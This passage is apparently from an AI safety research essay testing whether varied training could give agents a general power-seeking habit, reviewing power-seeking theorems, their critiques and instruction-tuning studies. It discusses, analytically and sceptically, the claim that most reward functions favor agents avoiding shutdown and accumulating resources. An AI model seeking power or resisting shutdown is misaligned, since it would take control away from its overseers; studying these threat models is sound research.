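In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models do arithmetic with a large collection of narrow rules rather than a shared procedure, even though one method of addition works for any pair of numbers. On short problems such as 226 − 68, a few attention heads move the numbers and the operation to the end of the text, where neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this accurately.

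Of these neurons, 91% followed simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more probable. Many neurons each slightly raise the probability of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the most likely output. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They found that it already explained most of the models' arithmetic early in training, so it does not seem to have replaced an earlier general method.

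The four operations only partly shared these rules. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the rest also mattered for at least one other operation.

Success on a wide range of problems is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a general procedure. The ten-task agent might likewise look around using many small rules, such as listing the contents after opening a folder and scrolling after opening a long file.

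A narrow rule can nevertheless be a subroutine that many tasks share. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active in ordinary sums, and also when the model predicts the end time of an observation in an astronomical table or the year in a journal citation. The rule covers only one pair of final digits, but it helps with many kinds of text, so training on each kind can reinforce it.

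### When tasks harm each other

Learning several tasks together can also make a network worse at one of them, which researchers call negative transfer. Caruana trained a network to predict what a robot would sense 1, 2, 4 and 8 meters ahead. Compared with separate networks, joint training reduced the error by 11% at 8 meters but raised it by 3% at 1 meter. The increase was not statistically significant, but Caruana conjectured that joint training may often help hard tasks at the expense of easy ones, which have less to gain. Standley and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks perform worse on some pairs of computer-vision tasks when they learn both together.

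Negative transfer may come from conflicting gradients. Caruana's experiment with private solutions suggests that it may also happen when one task pulls the hidden layer away from a solution that would have suited the other. Negative transfer is evidence against the idea that adding tasks always improves a network's general routines. It still depends on some sharing, because tasks that used entirely separate weights could not harm each other. If the agent's harder tasks trained it to look around thoroughly, for example, it might do the same when renaming photographs and run out of time.

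### Procedures on demand

That example comes close to a shared disposition, because the agent would look around even where doing so does not help. None of these studies tested whether an agent acts a certain way when no task calls for it, but some show whether a shared procedure stays inactive when a task does not need it.

When Driscoll and colleagues switched off the units in their networks involved in responding in the opposite direction, activity on tasks with a same-direction response hardly changed. Mohapatra and Bassett's edit also suggests that a signal about the task controls what the shared heads do. Both results fit a goal-conditioned policy.

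Merullo and colleagues' color task is an exception. The heads that mark words to ignore were active there but did not help, and replacing their activity with activity from another text improved the model's preference for the right color by 1% to 3%. A procedure useful for one task had carried over to another, where it did slight harm.

This is still far from a habit of gathering resources, since the heads affect only which word comes next. GPT2-Medium was also poor at the color task to begin with, so its training may have put little pressure on it to switch the heads off. An agent that had practiced such a task until it succeeded reliably might have learned to switch them off.

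## Which behaviors pay off across many reward functions

The argument about gathering resources needs its third premise, that some instrumental behaviors raise reward on most training tasks, because a network can learn a routine, share it between tasks and keep it even if it helps on very few of them. Most of the mathematical work on this question is about keeping options open. Having money, staying switched on and not breaking things all leave an agent with more options later, so a result about options would apply to much of Bostrom's list.

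### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can't come back. Door A leads to one outcome, and door B leads to a choice of three. In each task, the outcomes have independent random rewards, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent sees the rewards only after going through a door, and then takes the best outcome it can reach.

The four outcomes are equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind B in three quarters of tasks. On average, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.75, the average of the highest of three such random numbers. Suppose also that one adjustable number sets the probability q of choosing B on every task. The average gradient on it has the same form as the one for looking around:

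q(1 − q)(value of B − value of A)

When the agent chooses each door half the time, this is ¼ × 0.25, or about 0.06. Training on many such tasks would teach the agent to generally prefer door B, even though no task rewards having options in itself.

Each extra option adds less than the one before. If B leads to n outcomes, its average value is n/(n + 1), so a fourth outcome adds 0.05 and a hundredth adds only 0.0001. These rewards push the agent to have a few options, but hardly push it to keep accumulating them. The benefit of extra options shrinks more slowly when few outcomes earn any reward. If each outcome has a 1% chance of success, going from 10 options to 100 raises the chance that at least one succeeds from about 10% to 63%.

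B's advantage also requires the agent to learn what the task rewards. Without that knowledge, it chooses blindly behind B and gets an average reward of 0.5, the same as behind A, so the average gradient is zero. With only a few tasks, however, one of B's outcomes will happen to have the highest average reward, and the agent can always choose that one. This adds about 0.08 for ten tasks and less as the number of tasks grows. Learning the rewards, in turn, helps only when the agent has options, so it adds 0.25 to the average reward behind B and nothing behind A.

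If the agent knows the task before it chooses a door, as an agent with clear instructions would, it should take A in the quarter of tasks where A's outcome is the best. That earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.75 for always choosing B. If the agent starts by choosing each door half the time on every task, the general preference for B still gets a push of about 0.06. Tasks where B is better contribute 0.075 to this, and the others subtract 0.0125. As the agent learns to tell the tasks apart, it chooses B almost always when B is better and almost never when A is better. The factor q(1 − q) then approaches zero on both kinds of task, and the push disappears. The agent would learn the general preference early and add exceptions later, though the preference might resurface when the agent can't interpret its instructions.

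Finally, suppose that going through B carries a penalty of 0.3. B is then worth 0.45 on average, less than A, so training pushes the agent toward A. The best outcome still lies behind B in 75% of tasks, but after the penalty B gives more reward than A in only 45% of them. Any penalty above 0.25 pushes the agent toward A, and a penalty above 0.5 would do so no matter how many outcomes B had.

| What the agent faces | Value of A | Value of B | Average gradient toward B when q = ½ |
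|---|---|---|---|
| It learns the task behind the door | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.0625 |
| It never learns the task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It knows the task from the start | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.0625, then falling toward 0 |
| It learns the task behind the door, and B costs 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.0125 |

### POWER and the symmetry argument

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this kind of reasoning to a large class of environments. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by γ. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total. Their measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve is

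POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, and the reward function R assigns a reward to every state. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R earns starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. If the agent remains in its chosen outcome forever, the room behind door A has a POWER of 0.5 and the room behind door B has 0.75, whatever the discount rate.

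The average depends on which reward functions go into it. If all of them reward only the outcome behind A, the room behind A has more POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on one choice of average, so they compared each reward function with versions that assign the same rewards to the outcomes in a different order. Any four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward is behind B in 18 of them and behind A in six.

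The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes A the better door, swapping the reward of A's outcome with that of one particular outcome behind B makes B the better door. Different starting functions give different results after the swap, so each reward function that favors A has its own partner that favors B. "Most reward functions" means that in every family of reward functions that are rearrangements of one another, at least as many favor B as favor A. This counts every function equally, regardless of how often anyone would use it in practice.

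For the argument to work at every discount rate, the options behind B must contain a copy of those behind A. That is, swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn every pattern of visits available behind A into one available behind B, with the same timing. There must also be no other way to reach the states behind either door. A one-step delay before B's outcomes is enough to break the match, and Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

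The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that maximizes only its average reward in the very long run. Delays don't affect that average, so only the states or cycles where the agent can settle have to match. This case leads to the best-known conclusion, that most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown, because an agent can't leave a shutdown state and usually has many other places to settle. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

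An action that leads to more POWER can still be the worse choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads directly to two outcomes, and another leads to a junction from which the agent can reach the same two and a third. With independent, uniform rewards, the junction has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the direct route. But an agent that knows its task and slightly prefers to save time should take the direct route in two thirds of cases. An agent with clear instructions will often lose time in the same way if it stops to collect options.

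### Decision-makers that are not optimal

The theorems assume optimal policies. Real agents don't follow these, so the theorems need an extension before they apply to anything that gradient descent produces. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* replaces optimality with a much weaker condition, called retargetability. The condition applies to any process that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The process is retargetable from A to B if the same swap turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Then, for any setting, at least as many of its rearrangements favor B as favor A. If there are n such swaps and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many rearrangements favor B as favor A.

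One version of Pac-Man can end in death, a cherry or an apple. If the agent values these endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and survival is better in the other four. In the example with two doors, the outcome behind A can be swapped with any of the three behind B, so B is the better choice in 18 orders and A in 6.

An agent that always picks the worst outcome is also retargetable, and it goes through door B for most reward functions because the worst outcome is usually there too. An agent that picks an outcome at random and then heads for it is also retargetable. But an agent that picks a door at random shows no preference for B. The result therefore depends on the agent choosing between outcomes, whether or not it chooses well.

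An agent that chooses between actions rather than outcomes can have the opposite tendency. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the player survives only by climbing down the ladder. If the agent's setting attaches rewards to the moves, at least four times as many settings favor one of the other moves as favor the ladder, so most of these agents die. If the setting attaches rewards to later outcomes, most of the agents climb down, since nearly all outcomes require being alive. An agent that runs on heuristics doesn't predict outcomes, so it may not show the tendency the theorems describe unless training has selected the heuristics for their outcomes.

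Training must also be able to find those outcomes. DQN, an early method for training game-playing networks, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change in the reward can make it produce a policy that leaves. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might learn to fetch a sword there if the reward for the sword were higher than the reward for the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so will tend to produce agents that seek power. It seems right that better methods will at least be able to produce such agents, since a method that can train an agent for many purposes can also train it for purposes that need many options.

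However, the theorem compares separate training runs, each with its own reward function. A developer who trains one agent on a thousand tasks has in effect chosen a single setting, the whole list of tasks. The theorem then implies something about most rearrangements of that list, but not that keeping options open increases reward on most of the tasks in it. To reach the third premise, one has to treat the tasks as a sample of reward functions, and then the conclusion depends on the mix of tasks in the sample.

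### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of control that doesn't use reward functions. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. When each action's effect is deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. The agent can bring about three observations behind door B, so its empowerment there is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. It is zero behind door A, where the agent can bring about only one.

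Turner and colleagues point out that empowerment can depend on an arbitrary choice of n. In one of their examples, it has one value for odd n and another for even n, so it never settles as n grows. Empowerment also doesn't always reflect an agent's control over intermediate states. It can be the same in two environments even though, in one of them, the agent can choose its intermediate and final states independently. They suggest that a version based on whole sequences of states might fix this.

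Empowerment leaves out rewards, which is a bigger drawback for predicting what training reinforces. Door B offers 1.6 bits whether or not the agent knows the task, and whether or not choosing the door carries a penalty of 0.3, but the gradient can be positive, zero or negative depending on these details. Empowerment would be a good guide if the agent were rewarded for empowerment itself, but an ordinary agent is rewarded for its influence only when a task makes use of it.

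### How training tasks differ from random rewards

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to write good reward functions rather than drawing them at random, but reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad forms of power-seeking. Thorstad argues that rearranging the values in a reward function reveals little about any actual agent. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could have had the opposite preference, but only in the sense that the values assigned to the two actions can be swapped on paper. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions makes most rearrangements favor a crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one. An agent that learned its values from reasonably good training might likewise be in little danger of having them rearranged.

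The third premise depends on the training tasks, which can be skewed in either direction. All ten of the computer agent's tasks reward it for finishing the work and handing it over, which ends the episode. A count of all possible reward functions suggests that most favor avoiding any particular end state, but every task on this list rewards reaching one. Developers might instead choose hard tasks with missing information, where an agent that acts at once usually fails. Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that many real tasks require resources is a claim about this sample of tasks, so counting rearrangements can't confirm it.

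Counting tasks also ignores the size of the reward difference on each one. Suppose B earns 0.1 more than A on nine tasks and 1 less on the tenth. B's average reward is then 0.01 lower than A's, so training pushes the agent toward A. The same problem arose with gradients of different lengths, where one task could outweigh all the others.

Thorstad uses a thought experiment to raise another problem. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there over doing anything else. If we accept this, developers could make agents safe by building a Dreamland for them. We could instead object that a sensible agent would value these states about equally, however many there were. In that case, the number of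 states is a poor guide to behavior, but the original argument about shutdown also relied on it.

The two-door example has the same weakness. Suppose A's outcome is a finished document that the agent can save under ten file names. If each name counts as a separate outcome with its own reward, A leads to ten outcomes and B to three, so the best one lies behind A in 77% of tasks. If file names don't affect the reward, the figure is 25%, as before. The training tasks determine which differences between outcomes count, so a developer has to examine the tasks before using the theorems to predict anything about them. This is the most damaging objection to using the theorems as evidence for the third premise, although it doesn't affect their mathematical validity.

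### What random goals favor

Philosophers have asked what instrumental rationality alone would lead an agent to do if its goals really were random. Like Thorstad, Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates what is useful from what an agent will pursue, but he stresses that pursuing something has drawbacks and may fail. Any ability without drawbacks is worth having, even the ability to dance the Macarena.

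Gallow then imagines an agent whose desire for each possible future is an independent random draw. In a single choice between two acts, this agent is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. The two-door example gives a different result because door B contains three plans rather than a single act. Each plan beats A half the time, but the best of the three beats A three quarters of the time. Gallow finds the same bias in a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the agent takes one. With five prizes, the agent waits on the first day four times out of five.

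This bias toward having more choices is weaker than it sounds. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Most plans start with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is more likely to play than to take the safe option. The bias can therefore conflict with staying alive, and keeping more choices possible does not guarantee that the agent will have them.

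Gallow also finds a bias toward plans that leave less to chance. The value of a plan with many possible results is an average over good and bad ones, so such a plan is seldom the best available. Gathering resources makes more plans possible but often makes their results harder to predict, so the two biases work against each other. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow agreed that random agents favor power-seeking plans to some extent because there are more of them, but did not know which bias would be stronger.

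In the doors example, either the number of options or the certainty of their outcomes can matter more. If each of B's three options gives an even chance of two outcomes, B's value falls from 0.75 to 0.675, which is still more than A's 0.5. But if A offers two certain outcomes and each of B's three options gives an equal chance of four, A is worth 0.67 and B only about 0.62. An agent in training might likewise do better with two tools it understands than with three it doesn't.

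Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and defends a limited version of the claim about power. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. The agent's goals are random in the sense that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values. "Wider" can be defined in several ways, which support conclusions of different strengths.

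| X gives more power than Y if | An agent with random goals is |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | more likely to choose X |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, with room to improve each one in any direction | almost certain to choose X |
| X offers a relabeled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | at least as likely to choose X |
| X offers a relabeled copy of Y's lotteries, with room to improve each one in any direction | more likely to choose X |

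With some idealization, free information meets the condition in the top row, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Survival does too, if a living agent can bring about the same outcome as being dead by doing nothing. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, because the argument has to assume that money or computing power helps with every possible end. The results are less trivial than Gallow's comparison with the Macarena suggests, because an agent that is almost certain to prefer X would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

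However, no definition can rank every pair of situations. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½ and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent satisfied with three of the four outcomes does better with the first action, which guarantees success, than with the second, which succeeds only 5/6 of the time. An agent that wants just one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a ½ chance instead of ⅓.

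Training tasks differ in the same way. Renaming photographs has many acceptable results and a few disastrous ones, such as deleting the photographs, so it rewards the power to prevent accidents. Finding a bug may have one correct answer, so this task rewards the power to search for that answer. The mixture of tasks determines which kind of control training reinforces, and there may be no single power-seeking habit that all of them reward.

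Tarsney expects the claim to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Most training tasks are probably closer to the second case, because they offer modest gains in control with some downside. A practice computer could be an exception if the agent can easily give itself full control over it. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. For example, if each person in a group of friends would accept anyone's choice of pizza, they all have complete power over the order. An agent can't learn whether to take power from others in a task that has no other agents.

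### From optimal policies to trained networks

Even if the training tasks were perfectly symmetric, gradient descent might not learn to keep options open. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. In their example, some sequence of actions would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that the person has the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policy an agent knows. By this measure, an option adds nothing to an agent's POWER if it leads only to outcomes that the agent can't find.

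In the two-door example, suppose the agent picks the best outcome behind B with probability p and otherwise picks at random. B's average lead is then 0.25p, and the gradient toward B is

0.25 × p × q(1 − q)

An agent that can't yet use its options has p = 0, so training doesn't push it to keep them. It also practices choosing behind B only when it goes there, so p grows slowly when q is small. A larger p makes q grow faster and vice versa, as with the two weights in a two-layer network. If this is typical, agents should learn to use options before they learn to keep them, and an agent that almost never tries door B may learn neither. A language model that can already follow instructions starts out better at both.

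Training may also reinforce a simpler habit that earns the same reward. If B is always on the right, the network can learn to turn right without representing the number of outcomes. The theorems don't distinguish between these policies, because both are optimal in that environment. The policies behave differently only when training varies the position of the doors or the agent meets a new building. Turner and Tadepalli write in a note that reward changes the network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained policy will pursue reward in new situations. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained agents keep options open.

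### Short episodes and costs

Options take time to acquire, and most training episodes are short. Suppose the agent collects its outcome's reward on every remaining step of an episode with N steps, and B's outcomes take d steps longer to reach. B is the better choice only if

0.75(N − d) > 0.5N

which means that N must be more than three times d. Setting up a tool that takes 30 steps would pay off only in episodes longer than 90 steps. If the grader instead gives a single reward at the end, the delay costs nothing until it makes the agent miss the time limit, and then it costs the whole reward.

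Discounting has a similar effect. When the discount factor γ is close to 0, only the next reward matters. Turner and colleagues note that two doors are then equally likely to be the right choice if the rewards in their first rooms are equally distributed. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

These conditions favor gathering information over gathering resources, since listing a folder takes one step and can help with the next, while money or extra computing power usually takes longer to acquire and use. A goal-conditioned policy that reads a clear instruction at the start also benefits less from preparing for other goals, though it may still need to locate the files. Longer tasks would weaken this contrast. An agent that works on one project for weeks has enough time to make a large effort to gather resources worthwhile,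 and if its instructions change along the way, it again faces the situation where door B is the best choice.

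## What more tasks do in instruction tuning

The fourth premise is that more varied training makes a behavior less dependent on the contexts in which a network learned it. This is easiest to test in instruction tuning, because researchers can count the tasks. They take a language model already trained to predict text and train it further on many tasks, each written as an instruction with a correct answer to imitate. They then test it on types of task left out of this training. If adding training tasks improves results on those types, the model must have learned something that carries over to them.

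Reading and following the instruction helps on all of these tasks. None of them gives the model anything to gather or keep, so the results can show how a habit spreads to new contexts, but not whether a habit of gathering resources would also spread.

### From 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, trained a Google model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten differently worded instructions for each dataset. To test the model on one cluster, they trained a separate copy on the others. For example, the copy they tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) had not been trained on any task of that type. FLAN, given no solved examples in its instructions,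 beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

Wei and colleagues then held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis and had not flattened at seven. On held-out tasks, the training helped models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights but made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. The researchers suggest that learning about 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity.

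Results from a second model, T0, cast doubt on that explanation. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0, with 11 billion weights, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from four held-out types of task, although GPT-3 was about 16 times as large. A version with only 3 billion weights also improved. The paper gives two possible reasons for the difference from FLAN: T0's original model had learned by filling in missing words, and T0's instructions were more varied. The median score rose on all five datasets in the comparison when the number of training datasets increased from 39 to 49, and again when it increased to 55.

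Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, extended the curve to many more tasks. They collected 1,616 tasks, trained on 757 in English and tested on 119 others. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Their model, with 11 billion weights, scored 62.0, compared with 52.1 for InstructGPT, which had 175 billion. Training directly on the test tasks gave 74.3, so there was still room to improve.

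In a smaller model, the score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks, so each doubling of the tasks added about the same amount. The score had not leveled off by 757 tasks. Larger models did better at every size tested, but training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, about the same as the 48.4 that a larger model with 3 billion weights reached with 128.

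Also in 2022, Chung and colleagues trained Flan-PaLM on 1,836 tasks. But counts from different projects are hard to compare. The T0 paper groups its 62 datasets into 12 tasks, while an earlier collection it cites drew 61 tasks from nine datasets. Flan-PaLM's training tasks were therefore not necessarily 30 times as varied as FLAN's.

### What changes along with the number of tasks

Adding tasks to a training mixture usually also changes the number of examples, the variety of wording, and how closely the training resembles the test. FLAN's task clusters were added from largest to smallest, so each step brought more datasets and instructions as well as a new type of task.

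In the T0 experiment, the added datasets included sentence completion tasks. The researchers had originally held these out partly because they might be too similar to natural language inference, which was still a test task. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice on a closely related task rather than from the greater variety of tasks.

The number of examples seems to matter less for new tasks than for familiar ones. Wang and colleagues found that performance on held-out tasks stopped improving after 64 examples per training task. In *EvoLM* (2025), a model with a billion weights kept improving on familiar kinds of task as the number of examples grew from 50,000 to 400,000. Its performance on unfamiliar tasks peaked after two to four passes through the same examples and then fell.

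Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total number of examples at one million. They trained small transformers to rewrite strings of letters according to a rule. For instance, replacing "iss" with "art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". Each rule was a task, so adding rules left fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules always failed on new rules, even with thousands of examples per rule, while those trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded with far fewer examples of each.

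The rules also had to be varied enough. When every training rule involved a highly repetitive pattern, such as "aaabbbccc", models trained on 500 or fewer rules never generalized to less repetitive patterns. Mixing several kinds of pattern helped if there were enough rules. Having some rules appear more often than others did little harm with 10,000 rules, but with 1,000 it could leave too few that appeared often enough to help. Similarly, training an agent to rename a thousand folders might not help it use an unfamiliar kind of program.

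In a further experiment, the researchers trained a language model to apply algebraic rules. They tested it on harder expressions of one kind and varied how much of a fixed training budget went to other kinds. The model performed best when it trained on a mixture. Some training on other kinds improved its use of the rules, but too much left little practice on the kind tested.

Varying the wording of instructions can improve performance even when the tasks stay the same. Raising T0's average number of instructions per dataset from 1 to 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and made performance less dependent on wording on 7 of the 11. For FLAN, extra wordings made almost no difference, possibly because its instructions were less varied.

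Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran a clearer test in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One version of the training always named the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". Another replaced these names with random words, different in each example, and explained them in the instruction. The researchers then tested the models with new move names and, separately, on harder puzzles. The table gives success rates for a model from the Qwen family.

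| Training | Familiar puzzles and names | New names for moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| Varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Varied names and written-out reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 74% | 58% | 40% |

Training on varied names let the model handle new names but did not help it with harder puzzles. For those, it also needed training examples that included the reasoning behind each move. Variety therefore seems to help a behavior generalize mainly across the features that vary, a narrower effect than the fourth premise suggests.

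Recent work on choosing data also looks beyond the number of tasks. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) introduces NovelSum, a diversity measure based on the distances between training examples and how densely they cluster in different regions. An example counts for less if it closely resembles many others. NovelSum predicted the performance of two models, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, better than earlier measures, though only on tests of general conversation and instruction following.

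### The task-diversity threshold

Real instructions overlap in ways that are hard to measure. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by using numerical tasks. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. A transformer is given up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight inputs and a target, which is the weighted sum of those inputs plus some noise. To predict the target for the next set of inputs, it must work out the hidden weights from the examples without changing its own weights, a process called in-context learning.

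If training contains M different tasks, there are two natural ways to do this. The first assumes that the hidden weights must belong to one of the M training tasks. It averages their weight lists, giving each one an importance proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This method has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The second method, ridge regression, allows any weights but prefers small ones:

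ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression has the lowest possible loss when new tasks' weights are drawn from the same bell curve as the training tasks' weights.

Suppose each task has a single weight, the training tasks had weights 1 and 3, a new task has weight 1.6, and σ² is 0.25. After one example with input 1 and target 1.6, the first method estimates the weight as 1.08 and ridge regression estimates it as 1.28. After ten such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 1.56. The ridge estimate gets closer to the true weight with more examples, while the first method's estimate gets further away because the method puts more probability on the training task with weight 1.

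With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then varied the amount of data per task and found that its effect changed sharply between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more data per task generally pushed the model toward memorizing the tasks, but above it, more data brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would still have given a lower training loss.

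The threshold grew only moderately with the complexity of the tasks. It roughly doubled each time the number of hidden weights doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced performance. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold, though widening the original model did not.

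This is strong evidence for the fourth premise in a setting where every task has the same underlying procedure. The training tasks were also sampled evenly from the whole range that the test covered. Language model developers rarely have either advantage, and Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks.

### Why there is a threshold

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that their small transformer stopped memorizing because of how fast it learned the alternative, rather than because it ran out of room, which is the more obvious explanation. The transformer saw 100 labeled items and then had to label one of them again. Each item always had the same label, so the network could either remember the label or look it up among the 100. It memorized when training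 used far fewer than about 10,000 different items and learned to look labels up when training used far more.

In their simplified model, the two solutions use separate parts of the network. Let β measure how strongly the lookup part attends to the matching item, w how strongly the label it finds there affects the answer, and N the number of labeled items in view. At the start of training,

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

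where c₁ is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. The equation for w contains the same factor. As memorizing succeeds, c₁ falls and the lookup part learns more slowly. If c₁ reaches zero first, the network never learns to look labels up. More items slow the memorizing part and give the lookup part time to develop. This is another pathway race.

Gibson and colleagues tested the same idea by intervening in training. The lower of their two thresholds was at about 94 random processes. It roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of the general circuit, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of each process. Slowing the general circuit's learning did not affect what the network could store or compute, so capacity alone can't explain this threshold.

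The upper threshold, at about 7,000 processes, is more likely than the lower one to reflect a limit on capacity. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is probably closer to this upper one. Below their threshold, their smaller models also moved toward ridge regression at first and away from it later. Above it, those models kept approaching ridge regression even when training lasted four times as long. On this reading, whether a network finds the general solution depends on a race between generalizing and memorizing, and whether it keeps that solution depends on how hard memorizing is.

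Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for the urns, which has three fitted constants, also closely predicted behavior on regression and labeling tasks. It describes when networks favor each solution but does not identify the circuits behind them, so it could be compatible with a race.

Simpler models that can be solved mathematically have since reproduced the effect. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner that can change its features with one whose features are fixed, much like the rich and lazy regimes. Training on more tasks helped both learners on new tasks, but the one with fixed features became less accurate on its training tasks, while the other mostly just improved.

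### A procedure, a habit or a familiar format

The gains from instruction tuning could have at least three sources. The model might learn a procedure that many tasks share, or a habit of doing what the instruction says. It might also just learn the format, such as answering with one of the listed options and then stopping. All three would raise scores on held-out tasks, but only the first two fit the fourth premise's claim about behavior.

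Format explains much of the early results. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) describes models trained on task definitions stripped of almost everything except the list of possible answers. For tasks with free-form answers, the researchers removed the definitions altogether. These models did almost as well as those trained on complete definitions. Misleading examples in the instructions also worked nearly as well as correct ones when each task had 50 or fewer training examples. Training on such flawed instructions could still raise the ROUGE-L score from 22 to 46.

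Models also did badly when the format changed. On Wang and colleagues' test, T0 scored 32.3, barely more than the 30.2 of a similar model without instruction tuning. Copying the answer from one of the examples in the prompt would have scored 28.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that their style of instruction was too different from the one T0 trained on. In their own experiments, a model trained with one solved example per task scored 43.9 in that format but only 22.1 when it received a written definition instead. A model trained with both scored above 42 with either one alone.

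In T0's own results, median accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instruction and left only the passage to complete. The model had an ability that the instruction prevented it from using.

Such findings support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) concludes that superficial changes account for a significant part of what later training adds, especially in safety tasks, but not all of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that people have disagreed about the hypothesis partly because it never defined "knowledge"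 or "capabilities" precisely. Critics took it to mean that a little further training should be enough for a model to reach its best performance, which is false for many tasks.

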